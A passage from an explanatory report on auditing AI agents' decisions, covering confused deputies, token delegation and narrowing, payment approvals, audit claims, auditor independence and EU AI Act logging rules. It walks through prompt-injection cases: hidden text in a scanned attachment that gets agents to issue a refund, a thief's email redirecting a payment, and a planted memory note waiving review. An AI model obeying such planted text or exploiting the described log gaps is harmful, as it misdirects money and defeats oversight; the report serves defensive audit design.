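2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
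4. As a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

Read literally, this also covers the compiler's ordinary work. Users had no right to write to the statistics file either, but each request to compile a program made the compiler write there. Gallo avoids the problem by letting a person's privileges include operations they are entitled to cause, even if they can't perform them directly. Users were entitled to make the compiler add a line to the statistics file, but not to make it overwrite the bills.

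The same reading distinguishes an honest supplier from a thief. Neither can move money out of the company's account, but the company's rules entitle the supplier's contact, and not the thief, to change where a payment goes.

A provenance record can show that the deputy received a request and carried out an operation. It doesn't list anyone's privileges, so an auditor needs a separate record of permissions to check the first two conditions. Checking the fourth requires evidence of influence, such as a replay.

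Agents are easy to confuse in this way because any text in the prompt can act as a request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an imaginary complaints system at an Indian state revenue department, with three agents working under a local revenue officer. An intake agent summarises each complaint. A department agent looks up the file and drafts a response. An action agent updates the file and can refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees.

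One complaint arrives with a scanned attachment containing text that people can't see but the model can read. The text claims that the case was settled in the citizen's favour and orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The intake agent accurately summarises the attachment. The department agent treats the summary as part of the file and asks the action agent to make the refund. By then, the order seems to come from an agent with a legitimate role in the process, and nothing in the software has malfunctioned. The department agent is a confused deputy when it asks for the refund, and so is the action agent if it pays.

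### Grants and narrowing

A grant is a permission that states who may do what, issued by a party entitled to issue it. In-toto layouts are grants for software builds. For agents, the usual issuer is an authorization server that follows OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the owner's password. The server gives the agent a token, which the agent presents with each request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the token can identify the agent, the person it acts for and the scope of the permission. The service that receives the token can check these details by verifying the issuer's signature or asking the authorization server.

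An agent with a valid token can still be a confused deputy, which uses one person's authority to carry out another's request. Gallo points out that many systems check only whether a program has some authority that covers the operation. An agent that holds tokens from several people would pass such a check if it used a finance director's token to carry out a clerk's request. Tying a token to a cryptographic key stops other people from using a stolen copy, but doesn't stop the agent from using its own token for the wrong request. Kasselman and colleagues also require developers to keep credentials away from the language model, so that an attacker's text can't make the model reveal them. The model can still propose a harmful call, which the harness then makes with those credentials.

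Gallo's remedy is to tie authority to the chain of steps that a request sets off. Each step must be a genuine continuation of the one before, and may have at most the same authority. If C_i is the set of privileges available at step i, then

C_(i+1) ⊆ C_i

Therefore C_n ⊆ C_0, so no later step can use a privilege that was missing at the start. A privilege that one step drops can't return later. Under this rule, the agent couldn't use the finance director's token for the clerk's request, because the request never carried the director's authority. Gallo's follow-up, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), emphasises that the same agent with the same key and token may therefore be authorised to take an action for one request but not for another.

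The rule works only if someone can establish which request caused each step. Gallo assumes that this evidence exists and that nobody can forge it. The follow-up adds that a system must also check every relevant action and attribute each one to its cause. Attribution is difficult with a language model because the prompt contains both the clerk's request and the thief's email.

Even perfect attribution to the clerk wouldn't prevent the theft. The agent has used the clerk's authority to pay the wrong account, but it has gained no privileges, because the payment continues the clerk's request and stays within the clerk's limit.

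Designers link tokens into chains to narrow permissions across several agents. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token names the delegating party, the receiving party, the permitted actions and an expiry time, and includes a hash of the previous token. A chain must start with a human user, and each recipient must be the next party to delegate. These conditions let a reader trace the chain, but the reader must also compare the permitted actions in each token with those in the previous one to check that permissions did not widen.

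### A request for more than the chain ever held

Darapaneni and colleagues show how narrowing would stop the false refund. This is a shortened version of their record of the handoff from the department agent to the action agent:

```
hop:                  3
from:                 agent:revenue-dept
to:                   agent:action
requested tools:      issue_refund, update_status
granted tools:        update_status
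requested actions:    pay<=5000, update
granted actions:      update
attenuated:           false
trimmed:              tool_rights, action_rights
instruction_source:   retrieved_content
ttl_seconds:          900
budget:               5 steps, 5000 rupees
```

The program grants only the rights that are both in the request and among the department agent's own rights:

```
tools:    {issue_refund, update_status} ∩ {update_status} = {update_status}
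actions:  {pay<=5000, update} ∩ {update}                  = {update}
```

The department agent never had the right to make or pass on a payment, so it can't give that right to the action agent. A further check has to enforce this limit when the action agent calls a tool. Otherwise, the action agent could still call the refund tool, and the record would only show that it had no permission.

Two fields are easy to misread. The value `attenuated: false` means the request exceeded the department agent's rights, so it should raise an alarm. The budget of 5,000 rupees is the amount requested, not an amount the action agent may spend.

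According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a request for a right that the chain never held is a sign that the instruction came from outside the chain. But their model of delegation also allows for other causes, including an agent that misreads its goal and a developer who grants excessive rights for convenience. The `instruction_source` field is more specific because it traces the instruction to retrieved content. However, the field has to be preserved through two rounds of summarising, and the two main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other don't carry it, so the department would have to add it to every message.

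The check would also block an honest refund, because the department agent has no payment rights to pass on. The department would need another way to authorize refunds, such as a direct grant from the revenue officer. Narrowing stops an agent from gaining new authority but not from misusing the authority it has. If the department instead let its agent pass on the right to make refunds of up to 5,000 rupees, the hidden text would succeed, because the request would no longer exceed the agent's rights.

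A smaller flaw in the published code is that it compares rights as text, so an agent with the right `pay<=5000` couldn't pass on `pay<=1000`, even though that right is narrower. A working system would have to compare the amounts.

Darapaneni and colleagues also estimate the value of these checks with assumed figures. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance at each handoff that the request exceeds the sender's authority. Over eight handoffs, the chance that this happens at least once is

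1 − 0.92⁸ = 48.7 per cent

If narrowing stops 95 per cent of the excessive requests, the chance of an action outside the original authority falls to 3.2 per cent. If a check on the final tool call then stops 90 per cent of the remainder, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. The calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent, which is unrealistic if one attacker controls the text that passes through all of them. The model also includes a 34 per cent chance that the agents drift from the original goal over eight handoffs without requesting any extra rights, which neither check affects.

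Authority can also lapse between the check and the action. If an agent checks the clerk's limit at the start of a job and the company lowers it before the payment, the agent is relying on an old permission. In the refund example, each token expires after 900 seconds, so an old permission could remain usable for up to 15 minutes. Kasselman and colleagues require systems to stop using a stored permission once they are notified that it has been revoked.

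### Approving the exact payment

The thief's payment is within the clerk's limit, so a grant can prevent it only if the grant names the account as well as the amount and somebody checks the actual payment against it. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol from the company ChainIT, points out that approval controls are not usually tied to the instruction that reaches the payment network. A manager could therefore approve a payment to one account while the bank receives an instruction to pay another.

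*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the request that the agent sends after authorisation. If someone changed one digit of an account number in the request, it would no longer match the record.

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor needs this level of detail to confirm certain claims. They use the same model as in their proofs about missing log entries, where a rule is sound only if it never gives a wrong verdict.

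**Corollary 2.** Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule returns "supported".

*Proof.* If the claim that the agent followed the policy is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, there is a possible second world in which nobody gave that approval. The independent records never showed the approval, so they can be the same in both worlds, and so can the audited party's records. By Lemma 1, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

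The independent records might lack the approval because only the audited party recorded it, or they might omit one of its details. For example, an authorization server might log that a manager approved a payment of 4,200 euros but not log the account. The entry would be the same whichever account the manager approved, so an auditor can't use it to confirm that the manager approved the payment the agent made.

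The proof assumes the audited party can log an approval nobody gave. The model allows this because it rules out only invented actions. The assumption is realistic because an agent's own interface often records the approvals.

In their draft describing the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), whose audit fields came up earlier, Kasselman and colleagues say that confirmations in such interfaces "do not by themselves constitute authorization". If an agent pauses to ask "Pay this invoice?" and the user clicks yes, developers must tie that click to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send a request to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses it outside the agent's interface. They acknowledge that the existing standard for such requests doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

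The draft's minimum audit log is less strict. Filled in for the invoice, its seven fields might look like this:

```
agent:                  payagent
acting for:             clerk
resource:               payment tool
action and decision:    pay, allowed
time and identifier:    10:02:15, tx-7
risk state:             normal
revocations:            none
```

The log omits the amount and the invoice number as well as the account number. An auditor could look for these under the same identifier in another system, but only if that system recorded them. The draft describes a suitable tool, a transaction token that can include the amount and can't be reused with altered details. The minimum log doesn't require those details, and Zhao and colleagues recommend that it should.

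Approving every payment separately would be tedious, and people who see too many requests may start agreeing without reading them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a person could approve a batch instead. A manager might approve a list of twenty invoices, each with its amount and account, and an auditor could later check every payment against the list. Neither a batch grant nor an individual one shows that the manager understood what it covered. If the manager copied the account number from the thief's email, even a grant that specified the exact amount and account would authorise the theft.

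### Permission and history: together or apart

Some designers put permission and provenance in a single signed chain. In *AIP* (2026), a token contains the agent's identity, its permission and a record of the work, and each delegation extends the chain and grants narrower rights. *HDP* (2026) first records the scope of the original permission and the human who gave it, then adds a signed entry for each agent in the chain.

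A single chain gives the recipient the permission and its history together when it has to decide, and makes it harder to lose the link between an action and its permission. With HDP, the recipient can verify the whole chain using the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier. This would help a bank that receives an instruction from another company's agent and has no access to that company's logs. Reece (2026) notes in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing token systems were designed for a single organisation and a small number of handoffs.

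Other designers keep the history apart from anything that can grant permission. In Zhang's Agent libOS, evidence "explains a decision but never grants authority". *AID-Guard* (2026) also treats evidence as a separate layer. Its verifiers can check that an evidence graph is complete and correctly signed, but no program can use their findings as permission to act.

A log entry should not count as permission, because a useful log has to include failed attempts, false statements and text from attackers. If entries could grant permission, anyone able to write one could authorise themselves, and an old approval could be mistaken for a current one. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) limits what each kind of evidence supports. For example, a recorded approval is evidence that someone recorded a decision, but it doesn't show that the person had the right to decide.

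Keeping the two apart also protects privacy. A full history may identify many people and documents, while a bank needs only enough to check the payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens.

HDP's developers argue that agents currently have no way to tell a delegated instruction from one that an attacker has planted. A token chain would help if the planted instruction arrived without a token. But in the refund example, the order passed through two agents with legitimate places in the chain, and both could have added valid signatures. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a more modest claim for its own signed chains, which better describes what signatures can do here: they support audits after an incident but don't prevent prompt injection.

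The two positions are compatible if history can only restrict permission. Gallo's rule restricts it by stopping an agent from using a privilege that didn't come with the request. Information-flow labels can likewise block a payment to an account number that came from an untrusted source. The danger Zhang wants to avoid arises when history adds permission. A token chain avoids this danger if only the original issuer can create rights and later entries can only reduce them. The company can then keep its detailed log elsewhere and link it to the token with an identifier.

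### Which source settles a fact

A grant with an exact account number is only as trustworthy as the source of that number. Organisations often designate a system of record for each kind of fact, whose entry is accepted when sources disagree. A personnel system might settle who manages whom, and the authorization server might settle how much the clerk may spend. The supplier register can settle a supplier's bank account, but not whether the goods arrived.

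An agent can't recognise a system of record from its appearance, since the official source may be a badly formatted spreadsheet and a polished letter on company letterhead may have no authority. PROV has no relation for marking a source as official, so an auditor needs the company's own rule on which sources are official as well as the provenance record.

*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) formalizes such rules for groups of agents. Each claim has a certificate that names its issuer and the premises the claim rests on. Premises from outside must refer to sources with a declared authority and scope. A certificate stops counting when a valid later one revokes or replaces it. Certificates can't depend on one another in a circle.

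The ban on circles rules out a common mistake in payment checks. Suppose the clerk verifies the thief's email by calling the phone number in it, and the thief answers and confirms the new account. The clerk then accepts the email because of a call that the clerk trusts because of that same email. Calling the number in the register avoids this circle, unless the thief has already changed the register.

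Even the right source can be out of date. The company in our example rebuilds its register every night, so a change to a supplier's account on Tuesday morning might not appear until Wednesday. If the agent pays on Tuesday afternoon, it will get the old account from the designated source. To find this error, an auditor needs to know when the change took effect, when the register received it and when the agent read the register.

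An agent's saved copy of an authoritative record can become outdated. If the agent saved a supplier's account number in its memory last month, the number came from an authoritative source but won't change when the register does. Memory can also contain false rules. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a planted note saying that a certain kind of refund needs no review. The note looks like any other and affects every later case. For a payment, it is safer to read the register again just before sending the money, and to record the time and the register's version. A supplier's postal address may not need to be checked as recently.

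When sources conflict, the agent needs a rule for which one to follow. If only the register can settle an account number, the agent should use the register's number or stop, and somebody should treat the email as a request to update the register. At our example company, by contrast, a notice from the registered contact can replace the account in the register. Either rule can work, but an auditor has to know which one applied.

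Simpler rules are risky. If the agent always uses the newest information, a thief only has to send an email after the last update. If it accepts what most sources say, the thief can send three emails. Three of the company's own systems may also agree only because they copied the same faulty spreadsheet. Agreement is better evidence when the sources obtained the information separately.

Two sources can both have official status. After a merger, for example, each company may still have its own supplier register, with different bank accounts for the same supplier. The agent can't resolve this by choosing the more plausible account, since nobody has authorized it to decide which register prevails. It should refer the payment to someone who has that authority.

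The rule may also change after the payment. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* recommends that an audit finding identify the records checked and the policy version, so that later reviewers can apply the rule in force at the time. If the company adopts a new register in January, an auditor should still judge a November payment by the old one.

Designating a source as authoritative doesn't make its contents true. If a thief's account number got into the register through the spreadsheet of corrections, an agent that sent money to that account would have followed the company's rules. The auditor would need the register's own provenance record to find out who changed the number.

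## Judging one decision from its records

Suppose the supplier complains that its 4,200 euros never arrived, and both companies agree on an auditor. The records the auditor needs depend on the question. The auditor needs fewer records to check whether someone entitled to order this payment did so than to check whether the payment was right, and many more to check a claim about every payment the agent has ever made.

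### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Zhao and colleagues want the four elements of an auditable claim (policy, scope, records and decision rule) in place before anyone judges the claim. They adapt this from ISAE 3000, an international standard for professionals who give opinions on other people's statements. Before accepting such work, a practitioner checks that suitable criteria exist for judging the statement and that the evidence can be obtained. The claim "our agent is safe" fails this check because it specifies no criteria or records.

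In their worked example, a firm has an agent that summarises documents and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Rewritten as an auditable claim, this becomes:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
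| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support requires a complete delivery log and a valid grant for every email in it; anything else is undecidable |

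The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who read only the original statement might think that somebody checks the text of every message, but even a "supported" verdict on the March claim would not show that anyone does.

### The same claim in five states of evidence

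Zhao and colleagues then change which records the auditor has. They invented all the records for teaching.

| State | What the auditor has | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings before a run | The agent could email any address, with an approval step switched on | What it sent in March |
| B | For email `tx-19`, three logs that agree on the recipient and attachment, and a grant | This email complied with P-7 | Every other email |
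| C | For `tx-23`, a delivery, a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, and a complete grant log with no matching grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is false | What the user intended |
| D | For `tx-31`, an agent log that names no grant, and no grant log for that hour | The firm lost a record it should have kept | Whether anyone approved this email |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The account sent a fourth email | Whether the agent sent it |

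The settings in state A let the agent email anyone, though its task involves only one outside lawyer. That is a reason to tighten the settings, but it isn't evidence about what happened in March.

The verdict in state C doesn't depend on whether the user wanted to send the email. Zhao and colleagues leave intention and legal responsibility to other inquiries.

In state D, the auditor again finds no grant, but the lost hour of the log may have contained one. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, but not accuse the firm of sending an unapproved email. An auditor should also check whether the lost hour affects `tx-23`, because people can approve an email well before the agent sends it. If the server could have issued a grant for `tx-23` during that hour, the verdict on that email would become undecidable too, and the March claim would no longer have a proven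 exception.

In state E, the signatures and hash chain are valid, but the agent's log is one email short. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could probably tell which of these happened. An email from a person would fall outside the claim. An email from the agent would be a second violation if the grant log was complete.

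### Why one exception is enough

In State C, a single email refutes a claim about a whole month. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a refutation is legitimate, using the same model as in their proofs about completeness.

**Proposition 1.** Suppose a policy requires a grant for every action in scope. If the records show an in-scope action, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period has no grant covering that action, then "contradicted" is correct in every world with those records.

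*Proof.* The independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions, so the action happened in every such world. The audited party can't alter the grant log, and a complete log would contain any grant that covered the action. So no grant covered the action, and the claim is false.

Suppose the gateway delivered 400 of the agent's emails in March. To support the claim that every email had a valid grant, an auditor has to match all 400 to valid grants, because even a single unmatched email may be an exception. If the auditor proves that one email had no grant, the claim is false and the rest don't need checking.

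A claim about one decision is easier to support than a claim about a month of decisions. The three records in state B are enough to find that `tx-19` complied, even if nobody examines another email. Likewise, the auditor of the invoice can ignore the agent's other payments. Gaps in the records matter only if they could hide something about this payment, such as a withdrawn notice or a revoked permission.

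Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict, how often they wrongly find a violation, and how long they take.

### Grading the audit's independence

A company may use one AI agent to audit another. If both run on the same model, an email that misleads one may well mislead the other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in each of three respects. The principal grade (P) depends on who controls the auditor, the substrate grade (S) on which models, tools and other components the auditor shares with the audited agent, and the evidence grade (E) on who could have falsified the records without detection.

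| Grade | P: control of the auditor | S: shared components | E: the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider or operator could rewrite |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs with an outside anchor |
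| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared learned component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from attested hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

g = min(P, S, E)

An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for P. But if that auditor runs on the same model as the agent it audits and relies on the agent's account of what it did, S and E are both 0, and the grade is also 0, on the reasoning that an attacker needs only one weakness.

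Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the first agent missed. If the records contain a trace of the fault, their formula simplifies to

chance of reporting = d × (1 − β) × (1 − q)

Here d is the chance that the audit team reports a fault it has found. β is the share of an agent's misses that have a cause common to both agents, and q is the chance that the auditing agent misses a fault for reasons of its own. For an internal team using the same family of model, they set d at 0.6 and β at 0.9. They also assume that each agent misses 10 per cent of all faults, which makes q about 0.011. The result is

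0.6 × 0.1 × 0.989 = 5.9 per cent

They apply the model to an agent that checks invoices. These are the results for five audits and two of their four types of fault:

| Audit | (P, S, E) | Grade | Hidden instructions in a supplier's note | Operator rewrites the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, anchored logs | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% | 90.0% |
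| Internal team, different model and fixed checks, attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different model and fixed checks, provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Proposed minimum for high-risk uses | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% | 90.0% |

All these percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from observed audits. When they varied d from 0.4 to 0.8 and β from 0.80 to 0.95, the 5.9 per cent figure ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The zeros don't depend on d or β, but they do depend on the assumption that a rewritten provider log leaves no trace. The β of 0.46 for models from different suppliers has some basis in data, from a study in which nine language models from seven families together gave about as much information as two independent judges. But those models were rating text, and auditing an agent may be different.

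The model also does not count faults that human auditors find on their own. Its 5.9 per cent is the second agent's contribution, so it is not a forecast for a company's whole audit department.

The lowest score is a rough guide even within the model. The internal team with a different model gets grade 1 but finds more hidden instructions than the audit with grade 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested other ways of combining the scores and found that multiplying them ranked audits slightly better. They keep the lowest score because it shows which part of an audit is weakest, and they ask auditors to publish all three scores.

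An extra check can raise the share of errors among the decisions that pass. Suppose 1,000 payments pass a first check and 10 of them are wrong. A second check that misses the same kinds of error catches none of the 10 but wrongly stops 50 good payments. The error rate among the payments that go through then rises from 10 in 1,000 to 10 in 950. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model leaves out false alarms, so they ask auditors to report a measured false-alarm rate wherever they have one.

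A record with a high evidence grade can still cover less than it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that keeps digests of web pages to detect changes. For 74 addresses, its program had stopped reading at a limit of about 8 megabytes. Each digest was correct for the part the program had read, and signing it would have protected it perfectly. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what the recorder left out. For the invoice, this would matter if the harness had read only the first page of the supplier's notice and the date of the change was on the second.

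### When the record is right and the decision is wrong

With a clear question and a suitably independent auditor, the six premises about the invoice can go side by side. Suppose the auditor finds this:

| Premise | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The entries are genuine and unaltered | The harness log matches an anchor from the day of the payment | Holds |
| The entries are true | The bank's record gives the same amount and account, and the clerk remembers making the request | Holds |
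| No entry is missing | The mail server's list of messages the agent opened matches the harness log | Holds for email |
| The listed inputs influenced the decision | In ten replays without the email, the agent proposes the old account every time; blanking the request or the register entry also changes what it does | Holds |
| The instruction and sources had authority | The supplier confirms the notice by phone, on the number in the register, and the clerk was within the limit | Holds |
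| The process was competent | The notice gives 1 January as the date of the change, but the agent paid the new account in November | Fails |

The first five findings are about as good as an auditor can expect, but the payment was still a mistake. The new account wasn't open yet, so the money never arrived.

The auditor could have checked the premises in a different order. One false premise is enough reason to stop relying on the record, so it makes sense to start with the quickest check. Reading the notice takes a minute, while ten replays take longer and require access to the model. Checking one premise can also reduce the work needed for another. If a newsletter in the prompt made no difference to the payment, even in combination with other inputs, the auditor doesn't need to check whether its sender had any authority.

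Judging the agent's competence requires evidence from outside the run's history. For example, someone who knows the work can read the documents in the matter and decide what the agent should have done. For a common error, a simple program may do better. It could extract the date from each notice and stop any payment to a new account before that date. It would catch this error whenever it read the date correctly, but it would not catch other kinds.

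A second source is the outcome. The supplier can confirm that the money arrived, or the bank can report that it came back. This is strong evidence about whether the payment worked, but weaker evidence about the agent's judgement. If most changes of account take effect immediately, an agent that never reads the date a change takes effect will usually pay the right account. Wang and colleagues point out that even a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it. Outcomes are also known late, and a thief may have emptied the account by then.

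The agent's error rate on similar work is a third source of evidence. Suppose the company checks 300 past payments and finds no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test, so this agent's rate is probably lower. But if only six of the 300 payments involved a change of account, an agent that gets 30 per cent of those cases wrong would still have a 12 per cent chance of getting all six right, so the test is good evidence about ordinary invoices but poor evidence about the disputed one.

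Zhao and colleagues find a similar problem in their own benchmark, CatchBench, which uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to test methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than they need. One method, which combines five rules, has an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Its scores on individual sources range from 0.411 to 0.961. On two sources it does slightly worse than a rule that flags every configuration. On the source where it scores 0.961, a rule that looks only at the order of the declarations scores 1, so the high score partly reflects how the test was built. A buyer should therefore ask for results on each kind of case, along with a trivial method's score for comparison.

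In an international report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside evaluators test agents in changing, realistic environments before deployment. They also recommend reassessing agents during use, because an agent's inputs and surroundings change. An error rate measured in March may no longer apply if the company switched models in April. The provenance record shows which version made the payment, and so which test results apply to it.

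### When history is enough

An auditor can answer some questions from records without judging anyone's competence. If a rule requires a manager's approval before payment, an authentic approval given before the payment shows that the company met the rule, even if the manager chose poorly. A trustworthy record can also show which version of the software was running, or whether the agent opened the register before it paid. One reliable entry can show that something happened, but showing that it didn't happen requires a complete log.

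A decision's history can also show whether the result is correct when a fixed rule determines the answer. If the contract gives a 2 per cent discount for early payment, anyone with the invoice, the date and the contract can calculate that the company owed 4,116 euros. No such rule determines whether an odd phrase in a supplier's email should have made the agent suspicious.

### What Article 12 requires

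Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the law's main provision on logs, requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must let people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. They must make the system traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose.

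The article gives a minimum list of contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article leaves several things unnamed:

- who writes the log, and whether that party may also be the one under examination
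- whether changes to the log must be detectable
- how anyone would find out that an entry was missing
- which details of an action or an approval the log must contain

Bengio and colleagues describe regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. Of these three properties, Article 12 explicitly requires only that logging be automatic. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest an evidence grade of at least 2 for the logs to have value as proof.

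*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates from which the European Union's high-risk rules apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act's Annex III lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Lawmakers said they changed the dates because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For most systems already on the market by those dates, the rules apply only if the design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Whether an agent that pays invoices is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to.

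The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office inspect the premises of companies whose systems it supervises, appoint independent auditors, order companies to preserve documents, and fine them for giving incomplete or misleading information. These powers give companies a reason not to hide records, but an inspector still needs another source to notice that a record is missing.

Two standards should eventually provide more detail. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as a common set of logging requirements and an information model, to be used with a risk management system. The European standard, EN 18229-1, covers how to choose which events to log and what to tell users about logging, according to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*. Neither was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them in June in *Two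 standards, one architecture*. At the end of September, Zhao and colleagues found that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage and the European one was still awaiting approval.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from poor oversight. That is a good reason to record how people took part, but the paper's reading of the law is less certain. Article 12's general requirement is to record events relevant to its stated purposes, and that requirement doesn't specify how people's roles or oversight should appear in the log.

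### What fuller records cost

An auditor will usually want more records, but the people who appear in them may object. A complete trace of the invoice payment contains the clerk's request, the supplier's bank details and every email the agent opened, including any unrelated to the invoice. Bengio and colleagues warn that logs can become targets for attackers because they contain sensitive inputs and tool arguments. An attacker who stole this trace could use its contents to write another false notice.

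Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, and limit access and storage time. A gateway that checks payments against grants needs the amount, the account and an identifier, but not the whole email. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly suggest applying tamper-evidence only to the records that an audit will rely on, because stronger evidence means keeping more data for longer.

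Replacing data with digests doesn't protect data that is easy to guess. There are only a million possible amounts below 10,000 euros, counting cents, so a computer can hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. The recorder can prevent this by appending a long random number to the amount before hashing it and storing that number separately. If the company later has to erase the amount, it can delete both the amount and the random number. The digest stays in the hash chain, which still verifies, but nobody can recover the amount from it.

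Keeping less can also leave a company without evidence when a dispute arises. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activemind.legal, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. If a supplier notices a missing payment after eight months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log. To reduce this risk, the company could delete the text of the emails after six months but keep the smaller records (the grant, the bank's receipt and the anchor) until the deadline for disputes has passed. An auditor could then still establish who approved the payment and where it went, but could not replay the decision.

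Approving each of an agent's steps also takes people's time and delays the work. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from OpenAI for a ledger that lets users review the agent's actions afterwards instead. This works well for a calendar entry, which the user can correct, but is less useful for a bank transfer, which may be impossible to reverse.

A company can decide how carefully to check a payment based on the expected loss. Suppose a careful review costs 5 euros and a routine payment of 4,200 euros has a one-in-10,000 chance of going to the wrong account. The expected loss is 42 cents, so reviewing every such payment would cost more than it saved. If the chance rises to one in 100 when the bank details have just changed, the expected loss is 42 euros, and the review is worthwhile if it catches at least one error in eight.
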